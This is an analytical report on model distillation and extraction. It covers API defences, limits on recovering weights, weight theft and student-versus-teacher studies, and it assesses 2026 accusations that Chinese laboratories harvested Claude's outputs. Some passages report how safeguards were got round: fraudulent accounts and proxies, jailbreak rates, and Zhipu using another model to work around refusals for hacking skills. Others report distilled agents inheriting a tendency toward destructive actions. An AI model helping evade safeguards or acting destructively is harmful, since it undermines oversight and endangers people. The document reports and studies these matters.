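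OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the attack. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial providers now return at most the probability of the chosen token, and no longer let customers adjust logits. *Beyond Indistinguishability* describes common APIs as less restrictive, so these limits are probably not universal. Where they apply, even the width is expensive to find. Using only the remaining probabilities and response times, Ellis and colleagues estimated the widths of 32 open models with an average error of 23 per cent. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53 per cent. This took more than 200 billion tokens per model, which would cost $200,000 at an illustrative $1 per million tokens, compared with $200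 to find the exact width in 2024.

An owner can also disguise the model's width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide, look 1,024 wide by adding small random components to its last step, without materially affecting its predictions.

### How many answers would it take?

Even if someone invented a way to calculate every weight of a language model from the text it generates, they would need at least enough answers to contain as much information as the weights.

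A model with a trillion parameters of 8 bits each holds 8 trillion bits. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes at most 17 bits, so an answer of 2,000 tokens carries at most 34,000 bits. Even if every bit of an answer revealed one bit of the weights, the copier would need 8 trillion / 34,000, or about 235 million, answers. The first campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 involved about 16 million exchanges.

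Real text carries far less than 17 bits per token, because much of it is predictable. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports that language-model compression shrinks familiar text, such as Wikipedia, to about a tenth of its size. At four characters per token and 8 bits per character, a 2,000-token answer would contain about 6,400 bits after compression, and the minimum number of answers rises to 1.25 billion.

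The weights may also hold less information than their file size suggests. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which a model can only memorise, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The minimum would be smaller if a copier needed only that much, and much smaller still if the API returned 20 probabilities with each token.

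| Assumption | Bits needed | Bits per answer | Minimum answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token as informative as possible | 8 trillion | 34,000 | 235 million |
| Ordinary predictable text | 8 trillion | 6,400 | 1.25 billion |
| Ordinary text, 3.6 bits per parameter | 3.6 trillion | 6,400 | 560 million |
| Top 20 tokens and 16-bit probabilities at each step | 8 trillion | 1.35 million | 6 million |

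The true figures for text are probably much higher. When a model samples its tokens, its answers are unpredictable partly because of chance. If a copier asks a model to toss a coin 10,000 times, the answers contain 10,000 bits, but almost all of them record how the tosses fell rather than how the model works. A copier who already has a good language model can also predict most of the teacher's tokens, and learns little from those. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the most predictable 60 per cent of tokens in reasoning text contributed almost nothing to its total uncertainty. According to *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), such tokens are often word endings or fragments of code and mathematical expressions. Practical attacks also collect far more bits than the minimum. The 2020 attack on a 100,000-parameter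 network collected about 30 times as many bits as the weights contained.

The main obstacle to obtaining the weights is that nobody knows how to turn a model's answers into them. The counting argument shows that even a brilliant method would need an enormous number of answers. At $10 per million tokens, 235 million answers would cost $4.7 million and 1.25 billion would cost $25 million, a small fraction of a training bill in the billions.

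The argument assumes that the copier knows nothing else about the weights. Somebody with the developer's data, code and random starting values could in principle repeat the training and get the same weights without any of the model's answers, apart from small differences caused by hardware, which Jagielski and colleagues ran into. The argument also applies only to complete recovery, so it doesn't rule out recovering a single layer or a small model.

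Most importantly, we can conclude almost nothing from it about copying capabilities. A student that starts from a good base model needs only the skills it lacks, and these may take few bits to describe even when the teacher is huge. For example, a method for sorting a list takes a few lines to write down, whether the model writing them has a billion weights or a trillion.

### Stealing the file

A trillion 8-bit parameters fit in a one-terabyte file, which takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Whoever steals the file gets the exact model. Breaking in may be expensive, but each further copy costs almost nothing. SecurityWeek notes that advanced attackers can copy the weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never find out.

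Nevo, Karpur and colleagues examined how to prevent the theft of model weights in a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, and the report sets out five levels of security to match. The methods include using compromised credentials and exploiting software flaws for which a patch already exists, according to *Picking AI’s Brain* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Both the problems and the defences are familiar to anyone who guards valuable data.

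Training cannot protect a model once its weights are stolen. An owner might train the model so that its answers are less useful to a student model, but the stolen file would still run exactly as it does on the owner's machines, where it has to work because customers depend on it.

A company can keep a model's weights in a few places and guard them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) considers the techniques and know-how behind a model harder to contain, because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can pass some of them on. A thief with only the weights has one finished model but would still need that know-how to build its successor.

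## How close does an imitation come to the original?

Without a model's weights, a copier can only approximate it by training another model, called a student, on its outputs. In 2023, researchers found that students trained on ChatGPT's outputs picked up its style but gained no knowledge. By 2025, students trained on reasoning traces scored within a few points of their teachers on difficult mathematics. Part of the improvement came from the traces, and much of the rest probably came from better starting models.

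### Style without substance

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results were nearly as good as the original. Vicuna's developers estimated that their model reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea by training GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had already posted online.

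About 70 paid raters compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged roughly 70 per cent of the students' answers to be as good or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

On tests with right answers, the students had gained nothing. More conversations did not help, while a larger starting model did. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts about subjects covered in Wikipedia:

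| Model | Before imitation | After training on general conversations | After training on similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The raters were responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13 per cent of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81 per cent of the time. That was almost as often as a second answer from ChatGPT, which contained a list 83 per cent of the time. In one example, a student explained a machine-learning method using the same structure as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong. A rater without expertise could easily miss that. Gudibande and colleagues had removed programming questions from the comparison because the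 raters could not judge them reliably.

Narrow imitation worked much better. Fine-tuned on 6,000 factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT, the larger LLaMA closed 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it learned in pretraining. To match ChatGPT broadly, a copier would need either an enormous and varied set of answers or a stronger base model, and stronger base models soon became available for free.

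### Reasoning traces and better starting points

In January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and several much smaller students. It made the students by fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples of R1's output, without reinforcement learning. To find out how much training on R1's output mattered, DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares this model with the student of the same size.

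| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Student of R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems from a school mathematics contest) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The student trained on R1's traces outscored the same base model trained with DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on every test. It kept between 87 and 97 per cent of R1's score with about a twentieth of the parameters. The experiment doesn't show that imitation beats reinforcement learning in general, since a longer or better run might have narrowed the difference. DeepSeek also expected that adding reinforcement learning after training on the traces would improve the students considerably.

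The same month, a much smaller experiment produced a similar result. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50.0. It reached 56.7 when the software added the word "Wait" to the student's reasoning to keep it from finishing too early. Gemini scored 60.0.

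A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, and a grading model judged only 53.6 per cent of the solutions correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. The student seems to have learned to work for longer, check its work and try again. It already knew most of the mathematics, having scored 84.0 on MATH-500 before training. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also concludes from this experiment that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained weights. As in the 2023 study, fine-tuning brought out what the base model already had, and the Qwen model of 2025 had far more to bring out than LLaMA.

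A copier would have to extract more than 1,000 traces. Muennighoff and colleagues first collected traces for about 59,000 questions. They discarded questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then chose 1,000 from across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Training on the full collection was hardly better than training on the chosen 1,000, but models trained on 1,000 examples picked at random, or for length or variety alone, scored about 30 points lower on AIME on average.

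Larger sets of traces still help, with diminishing returns. Muennighoff and colleagues list a model of the same size from Bespoke Labs that scored 63.3 on AIME after training on 17,000 traces from R1. DeepSeek's student was trained on about 47 times as many examples and scored 9.3 points higher, a difference of about three problems out of 30. The choice of teacher also matters, but its effect is hard to predict. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that stronger teachers do not reliably produce better students.

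In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) at the computer maker Lenovo report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 10 on AIME and 30.4 on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek's distilled version of it scored 50.4 and 49. They describe these as their own test runs, but the distilled model's scores match DeepSeek's published ones to the decimal. That would be surprising for a rerun with random sampling, so these scores may not be independent confirmation. The original Llama's scores are more useful because DeepSeek's comparison left them out.

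Lambert thinks a frontier model's traces are most useful when a developer enters a new domain, such as research-level physics, where its own model cannot yet produce good examples. Even there, the developer's model needs extensive reinforcement learning afterwards to become competitive.

### Where copies fall short

Students do worst relative to their teachers on tasks unlike those they trained on. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter student trained on 37 successful traces. On 44 unfamiliar tasks, the teacher succeeded at 20 in one try. The student succeeded at 9 on its first try and 11 on its second, an average of half the teacher's score. This is a harsh test of distillation because the training set was so small, and a student trained on more traces might have done better on unfamiliar tasks.

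The student was also inconsistent. It solved 14 different tasks over its two tries, so it solved only 6 of them both times. The paper also gives the 14 as 70 per cent of the teacher's score, but that comparison allows the student two tries and the teacher only one. The 50 per cent would matter more to a customer who wants a job done once.

DeepSeek's students show a similar weakness on AIME. The last column of this table gives the score when a model attempts each problem 64 times and submits its most common answer.

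| Model | Average single attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 52.7 |
| Student, 7 billion parameters | 55.5 | 83.3 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 |

With 64 attempts, the 7-billion-parameter student matches a student more than four times its size and beats a single attempt by R1. It can evidently find most of the answers, but it often fails on a given attempt. The copy is therefore much better for someone who can afford to run it repeatedly on each problem.

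*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) studied how this kind of failure happens by examining questions that students answered correctly before distillation and incorrectly after it. Some students confidently made up facts. Others reached the correct answer, then began an unnecessary check and changed to a wrong one. These students had learned to check their answers without learning to do it well. When the teacher continued from the same partial solutions, it kept the right answer 89 to 95 per cent of the time.

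Rare facts are a different problem, because a model cannot reason its way to a date it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including students of R1, and found that letting them think for longer did not solve this. Even the teacher, R1, gained little on facts over V3, DeepSeek's earlier chat model built on the same base. R1 scored 79.8 on AIME against V3's 39.2, but only 30.1 against 24.9 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and it did worse than V3 on the Chinese version. *DeepSeek-R1* gives no factual test for the students. The 2023 experiment suggests that a student can improve on facts if the copier asks the teacher about that kind of fact, so broad coverage would take many more questions.

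Small differences in reliability compound on long tasks. Suppose a teacher gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and a student 97 per cent, a difference that is hard to notice on a single step. If a task takes 50 steps and mistakes can't be fixed, the teacher succeeds 61 per cent of the time and the student 22 per cent. Real agents do correct some of their mistakes, but that takes the judgement that the students in *Distillation Traps and Guards* lacked.

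Long reasoning can be a problem for a small student. *Interaction Scaling* tried different limits on the length of reasoning across 18 hard tasks. The student solved 8 of them with a limit of 1,500 characters, 3 with a limit of 3,000 and 1 with no reasoning, so the best length depended on how long the student could stay coherent. DeepSeek had similar trouble when it applied reinforcement learning to two smaller models, which began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. These tasks are short compared with the day-long programming jobs that companies now give to frontier models, and a student's disadvantage on those jobs could be much larger.

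The teacher's own ability also limits what it can demonstrate. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) uses a teacher to correct a student's mistakes and keeps only corrections that reach the right answer. Any problem the teacher fails drops out of the training data, so the student gets no help with the hardest ones. Muennighoff and colleagues kept such problems in the data by including wrong solutions, but those examples still don't show the student how to solve them.

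### Equal scores and equal models

Two models have benchmark parity if they get the same score on a test. They are equivalent if a customer could replace one with the other for any task and never notice. Parity on a few tests is weak evidence of equivalence, partly because the tests are small. Muennighoff and colleagues' student solved 17 of the 30 AIME problems, and its teacher, Gemini, solved 18. If those 30 are treated as a sample from many similar problems, a model able to solve 60 per cent of them would usually score between 13 and 23. The student could therefore be as good as its teacher or noticeably worse. The comparison also covers only one exam, because technical errors kept Muennighoff and colleagues from running Gemini on their other two tests.

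A student can also beat another model in one subject and fall far behind it in another. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9 on competition mathematics, against 74.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On PhD-level science it scored 33.8 against 49.9, and its programming score was about half of GPT-4o's.

The answer also depends on how closeness is measured. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 63 per cent as high as R1 on AIME and 69 per cent as high on GPQA Diamond, a science test. The original Llama had already scored 30.4 on GPQA, not far above guessing on its four-option multiple-choice questions. Measured from Llama's own starting scores, distillation closed 58 per cent of the gap to R1 on AIME and only 45 per cent on GPQA. The final score matters to a copier deciding whether to use the model, but the share of the gap closed better measures what the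 teacher contributed.

Some of a student's resemblance to its teacher exists before distillation. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) compared how a small Llama model, the student, and one of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, the teacher, ranked the sentences of a mathematical reasoning trace by attention. The correlation between the two rankings was already 0.70 before training, and distillation raised it to 0.78. Distillation did change which sentences the student attended to most, but two capable language models apparently agree on much of this without it.

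### Does safety training carry over?

A student model may acquire its teacher's skills without its safeguards. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to retain safeguards, and its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), states that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. Hartman and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 that found distilled models often lose the teacher's safety training.

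The controlled evidence is more mixed. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, because they learned to decline as ChatGPT does. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. On harmless prompts, 20.3 per cent of the distilled models' responses were toxic and 10.5 per cent contained stereotypes, compared with 17.7 and 4.9 per cent for the instruction-tuned models. The distilled models did better on privacy. In one test that pressed the models to reveal private information, they leaked it 49.7 per cent of the time, compared with 96.5 per cent for the instruction-tuned models.

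These results probably differ because the training data differ. A student learns to refuse from examples of refusal, and ordinary conversations with ChatGPT contained many of them. A copier who collects programming traces and discards every request the teacher declined has removed those examples. Anthropic's unqualified statement is plausible for such a copier but too strong for distillation in general.

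Distillation cannot copy safeguards that run outside the teacher model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. R1 gave unsafe responses 85.9 per cent of the time by itself, and 4.3 per cent of the time when DeepSeek's separate risk control system checked the exchanges. A student trained on R1's text does not come with that system, and the same is true of the classifiers that American companies run alongside their models. The student's developer can add its own filters and safety training. Anthropic complained in October that companies had released distilled models near the frontier without matching safeguards, which is a criticism of those developers more than of the technique.

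Students can also pick up bad habits that nobody would find by reading the training data. VentureBeat's *Subliminal learning* describes an Anthropic study in which hidden traits, some harmful, passed from teacher to student during distillation. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found the same in agents, which act through software tools. In one setting, training on filtered data from an unsafe teacher raised a student's rate of unsafe behaviour by 34.3 percentage points, though the effect varied a lot between training runs. The student tended to choose the destructive action when instructions were ambiguous, but it still mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. Its scores on knowledge, science and mathematics tests changed by less than three points, so a developer who tested only capability would have missed the problem.

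Even a model's name can pass to a student this way. The LessWrong post *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports fine-tuning open models on answers to 1,000 everyday questions from teachers such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, after removing every answer that named a model or laboratory. Many of the students then identified themselves as GPT or Claude. One student of Sonnet 4 identified itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, which suggests that it had learned to write like Claude and attached a name it had learned in pretraining. Lambert had doubted that students would pick up this habit without the teacher's reasoning traces, but in this experiment they picked it up from ordinary answers.

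### Training data and untargeted skills

A copier may also receive some of the data that the teacher's developer collected. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developer has published its training data, including 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers generated a million samples from the 13-billion-parameter version and searched the real data for the closest match to each. Many samples were nearly identical to their matches. One reproduced a real multiple-choice question with only the wrong options changed.

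That pair scored 0.70 for similarity when compared character by character, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorised text, but 0.99 when compared by meaning. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of such repetition. They also trained a base model on data extracted this way and recovered a meaningful part of the original's performance. They conclude that distillation is partly indirect training on the teacher's own data, which for many developers is expensive and secret.

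The size of this effect in ordinary distillation is uncertain. The method was designed to make the model repeat its training examples, and it needs a kind of control over the prompt that closed models do not normally allow. A copier who sends their own programming questions will get answers to those questions, which may contain much less of the original data.

In a September 2026 threat report, Anthropic said its own research showed that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber operations, even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the copier capturing general reasoning ability, which improves performance on nearly every task.

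Muennighoff and colleagues' results give the mechanism some independent support. Their 1,000 training examples were mostly mathematical, yet the student model's score on PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics rose from 49.0 to 56.6. However, the examples included some science, and answering exam questions is very different from helping with a dangerous experiment.

Anthropic's finding is much harder to assess, because the report names no student model, test or score and does not quantify "little". The most informative experiment would compare a student trained on Claude's reasoning traces with the same base model trained on an equal number of traces from a weaker, freely available teacher. If both improved equally on biological tasks, the gain would come from reasoning practice that a copier can get without Claude. The tests would also have to separate skill from willingness,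 since a student that has only stopped refusing will score higher on dangerous tasks without learning any biology.

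## What have the large extraction campaigns taken, and how much did it help?

American companies have complained about Chinese distillation since January 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on ChatGPT's answers. In 2026 they started to publish figures on its scale, and Anthropic alone has now attributed more than 200 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese companies. It is much less clear how much those exchanges improved the companies' models.

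### The first accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three laboratories of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy networks, resellers that pass requests through many accounts to hide who is asking. Anthropic did not give dates for the three campaigns.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly on programming and using software tools. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million, covering programming, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000. It had Claude reason through varied tasks and grade answers. It also asked for harmless versions of politically sensitive questions, and Anthropic thinks it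 wanted to teach its own models to steer conversations away from subjects that China censors.

Anthropic identified the laboratories from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

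Lawfare, a law and security publication, noted that OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, less than 1% of MiniMax's total. OpenAI told the US House select committee on China that DeepSeek had accessed OpenAI's models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from.

The White House took up the accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he also wrote that the copiers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models but can sell something similar at a lower price.

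### Alibaba and the September count

Anthropic's next accusation was larger than the first three combined. In June, it told the Senate Banking Committee that operators affiliated with Alibaba had sent Claude 28.8 million queries between April and June through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts (Hoefer, 2026, *28.8 Million Queries*). In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at 151 million and described campaigns by six other companies. It gave figures for five of the seven companies, totaling about 190 million exchanges.

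| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | What the company used Claude for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning traces for software engineering, agents and long tasks |
| Moonshot | May–July | 23 million | 250,000 | Reasoning traces and answers to its own customers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | Reasoning traces and answers to its own customers |
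| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | Cleaning reasoning traces, grading, writing tasks |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | Improving and grading recorded programming sessions |

The totals depend a lot on how long Anthropic was counting. DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate is about half of Alibaba's. At that rate, DeepSeek would have reached about 79 million exchanges from May to July. The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their campaigns ran for all three months.

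The two figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The second is at least 122 million higher than the first. Anthropic gives Alibaba's peak as nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and at that rate the extra 122 million would take 41 days. Either Alibaba ran close to its peak for weeks after the June count, or Anthropic later linked more of the earlier traffic to it.

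An exchange in one row of the table can differ greatly from an exchange in another. Anthropic says that Alibaba saved Claude's reasoning and used it for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which is distillation in the ordinary sense. Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and displayed the answers as Kimi's. It saved at least some of the answers for training, but it was also selling Claude under another name. DeepSeek did the same with requests from some of its programming customers, one of whom was working with data from a Russian government agency and exposed live passwords for a database.

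Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, sent over 3 million exchanges in ten days in June, mostly to clean up traces it had already collected. It also wanted to improve GLM-5.3's hacking skills before releasing the model. Its staff tried Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of the safeguards. They then used another American company's best model to produce solutions and Claude Opus 4.6 to grade them. Xiaomi fed Claude recorded sessions between its own models and their users, to get cleaner training examples and to rebuild the programming environments used in those sessions.

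The count is also incomplete. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which Anthropic takes as evidence that MiniMax wanted the customers' conversations for training. Anthropic gives no figure for either company. A provider that counts suspicious requests will miss a laboratory that only buys transcripts, because that laboratory sends Claude no requests.

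### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and say the Chinese government probably knew.

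The agencies go much further than Kratsios did in April. They write that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is a weak argument, because a company can run an enormous extraction campaign and still get most of its model's ability from its own pretraining and reinforcement learning. To call distillation the core, the agencies would need to know what share of the final ability came from it. Their objection to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the training cost of V3 is stronger, since that figure excludes the cost of obtaining data.

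Their account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. They write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but most of those models did not exist when R1 and V3 first came out.

| Release date | DeepSeek's models | American models on the agencies' list |
|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2024 | V3 (December) | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| January 2025 | R1 | – |
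| February–April 2025 | V3-0324 (March) | Claude 3.7, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash |
| May 2025 | R1-0528 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July–August 2025 | V3.1 (August) | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| December 2025 | V3.2 | – |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI never used those names, but it released GPT-4o mini in July 2024 and GPT-4.1 mini and nano in April 2025. So at most three of the twelve models were available before the original R1.

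The agencies most likely had evidence of DeepSeek using the listed models at various times in 2025, and summarised it under the names of DeepSeek's two best-known models, V3 and R1, with the wrong dates. They may instead mean later versions of V3 and R1. DeepSeek kept the name V3 for models it released throughout 2025, and the last of these, V3.2, came out after every model on the list. But this doesn't fit the period the agencies give, because Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, all after mid-2025. It doesn't work for R1 either, because its last version appeared on 28 May 2025, six days after Sonnet 4.

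This matters because the original R1 made DeepSeek famous and persuaded many people that a Chinese laboratory could match OpenAI with far less computing power. The list is weak evidence that R1 was a copy. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are not reasoning models, so they are unlikely to have supplied the long reasoning traces R1 is known for. OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher at the time, is not on the list. DeepSeek may still have used GPT-4o's answers for other parts of R1's training.

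The agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is more plausible, but it also raises questions. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3. That is enough time to collect answers and run a late round of fine-tuning, but far too little for Fable to have shaped the whole model. Anthropic's report, which covers activity up to August, mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the more powerful Mythos models, and that was a failed attempt by Zhipu. Either the agencies have evidence that Anthropic did not publish, or one of the two accounts is wrong.

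Moonshot's list of teachers also includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download and use, so Moonshot didn't need a covert campaign to learn from it.

### Replies, and who holds the evidence

The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the memo as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, which instead quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute. Tian calls the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic. He correctly points out that companies throughout the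 industry distil models, but that has no bearing on who controlled the 25,000 accounts. He is also not neutral, since Anthropic later accused SenseTime too.

Anthropic is not neutral either. It competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot check the totals, sample prompts and campaign descriptions it has published against its account records. It also already supported controls on chip exports to China when it argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for them. It said that Chinese progress looks like proof that the controls have failed unless distillation is taken into account. The advisory gives Anthropic's account some support, but the agencies may have relied partly on the same records, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

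The basic accusation is still credible. Several American companies have reported the same behaviour, and Anthropic's account contains many details that the accused companies could contradict if they were false. MiniMax's switch to a new model within a day is hard to explain as ordinary use. Anthropic's records are good evidence of who asked Claude for what, but much weaker evidence for its February claim that the rapid advances of these laboratories "depend in significant part" on American models. The records don't show what the laboratories did with the answers.

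### How much training data is 151 million exchanges?

In April, the research group Epoch AI made a rough estimate of how many tokens MiniMax could have obtained from Claude. Following a suggestion by Nathan Lambert, *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, so 10 million exchanges would give MiniMax 100 billion tokens. The models DeepSeek distilled from R1 needed only about 4 billion tokens and kept most of R1's scores. Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, and Epoch AI agrees.

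On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges from the February report come to 1.5 billion tokens and Alibaba's 151 million to 1.5 trillion. Alibaba's total is a quarter of the text used to train Olmo 3 in the main part of its pretraining. It almost certainly overstates the useful data, because a programming agent sends a new request after each step and usually attaches the whole conversation so far. A task with 50 steps then counts as 50 exchanges, most of which repeat earlier text. If all of Alibaba's exchanges came from such tasks, they would amount to about 3 million tasks, which is still nearly four times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its student models.

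So Alibaba probably had more than enough data, even after discarding most of it. DeepSeek could also have gained a lot despite its small February total, since in the s1 experiment 1,000 carefully chosen traces nearly doubled a student model's score on a mathematics exam. Beyond a fairly small number of exchanges, the choice of questions and the base model's abilities matter more than the number of exchanges.

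### Would the Chinese models be much worse without it?

Epoch AI's estimate starts from computing power, on which Anthropic spent more than ten times as much in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Could distillation make up for a difference that large?

The evidence is patchy, as Epoch AI admits. Without distillation from R1, Qwen models would have needed several times as much pretraining computation to reach the same science scores, and hundreds of times as much or more to reach the same mathematics scores. Two benchmarks are a narrow basis, so Epoch AI also looked at broader comparisons. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the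 time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power by a factor of several but does not close it. If distillation made training three times as efficient, for example, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold.

DeepSeek trained the Qwen students on R1's text alone, not on its full probabilities as Epoch AI says, so the example is closer to an API customer's situation than Epoch AI thought. But DeepSeek owned the teacher and could choose from its complete traces, while a copier of Claude has to work with whatever output it can get. American companies distil too, so distillation narrows the gap only to the extent that it helps the follower more than the leader.

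*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, whose author works at Zyphra, an American company that also distils, argues that the effect has been oversold. It attributes the big improvements to reinforcement learning and says a laboratory can prepare a model for that without traces from a stronger one. The laboratory can have its own model attempt each problem many times and train on the solutions that work. This takes more computing power, but DeepSeek has already shown that a model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning without any traces to start from.

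The essay also compares distillation with the way American laboratories pay experts, through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. It argues that Chinese laboratories get similar material from Claude because this is cheaper and easier, and that they could instead hire from China's many experts. If so, extraction mostly saves them money and time.

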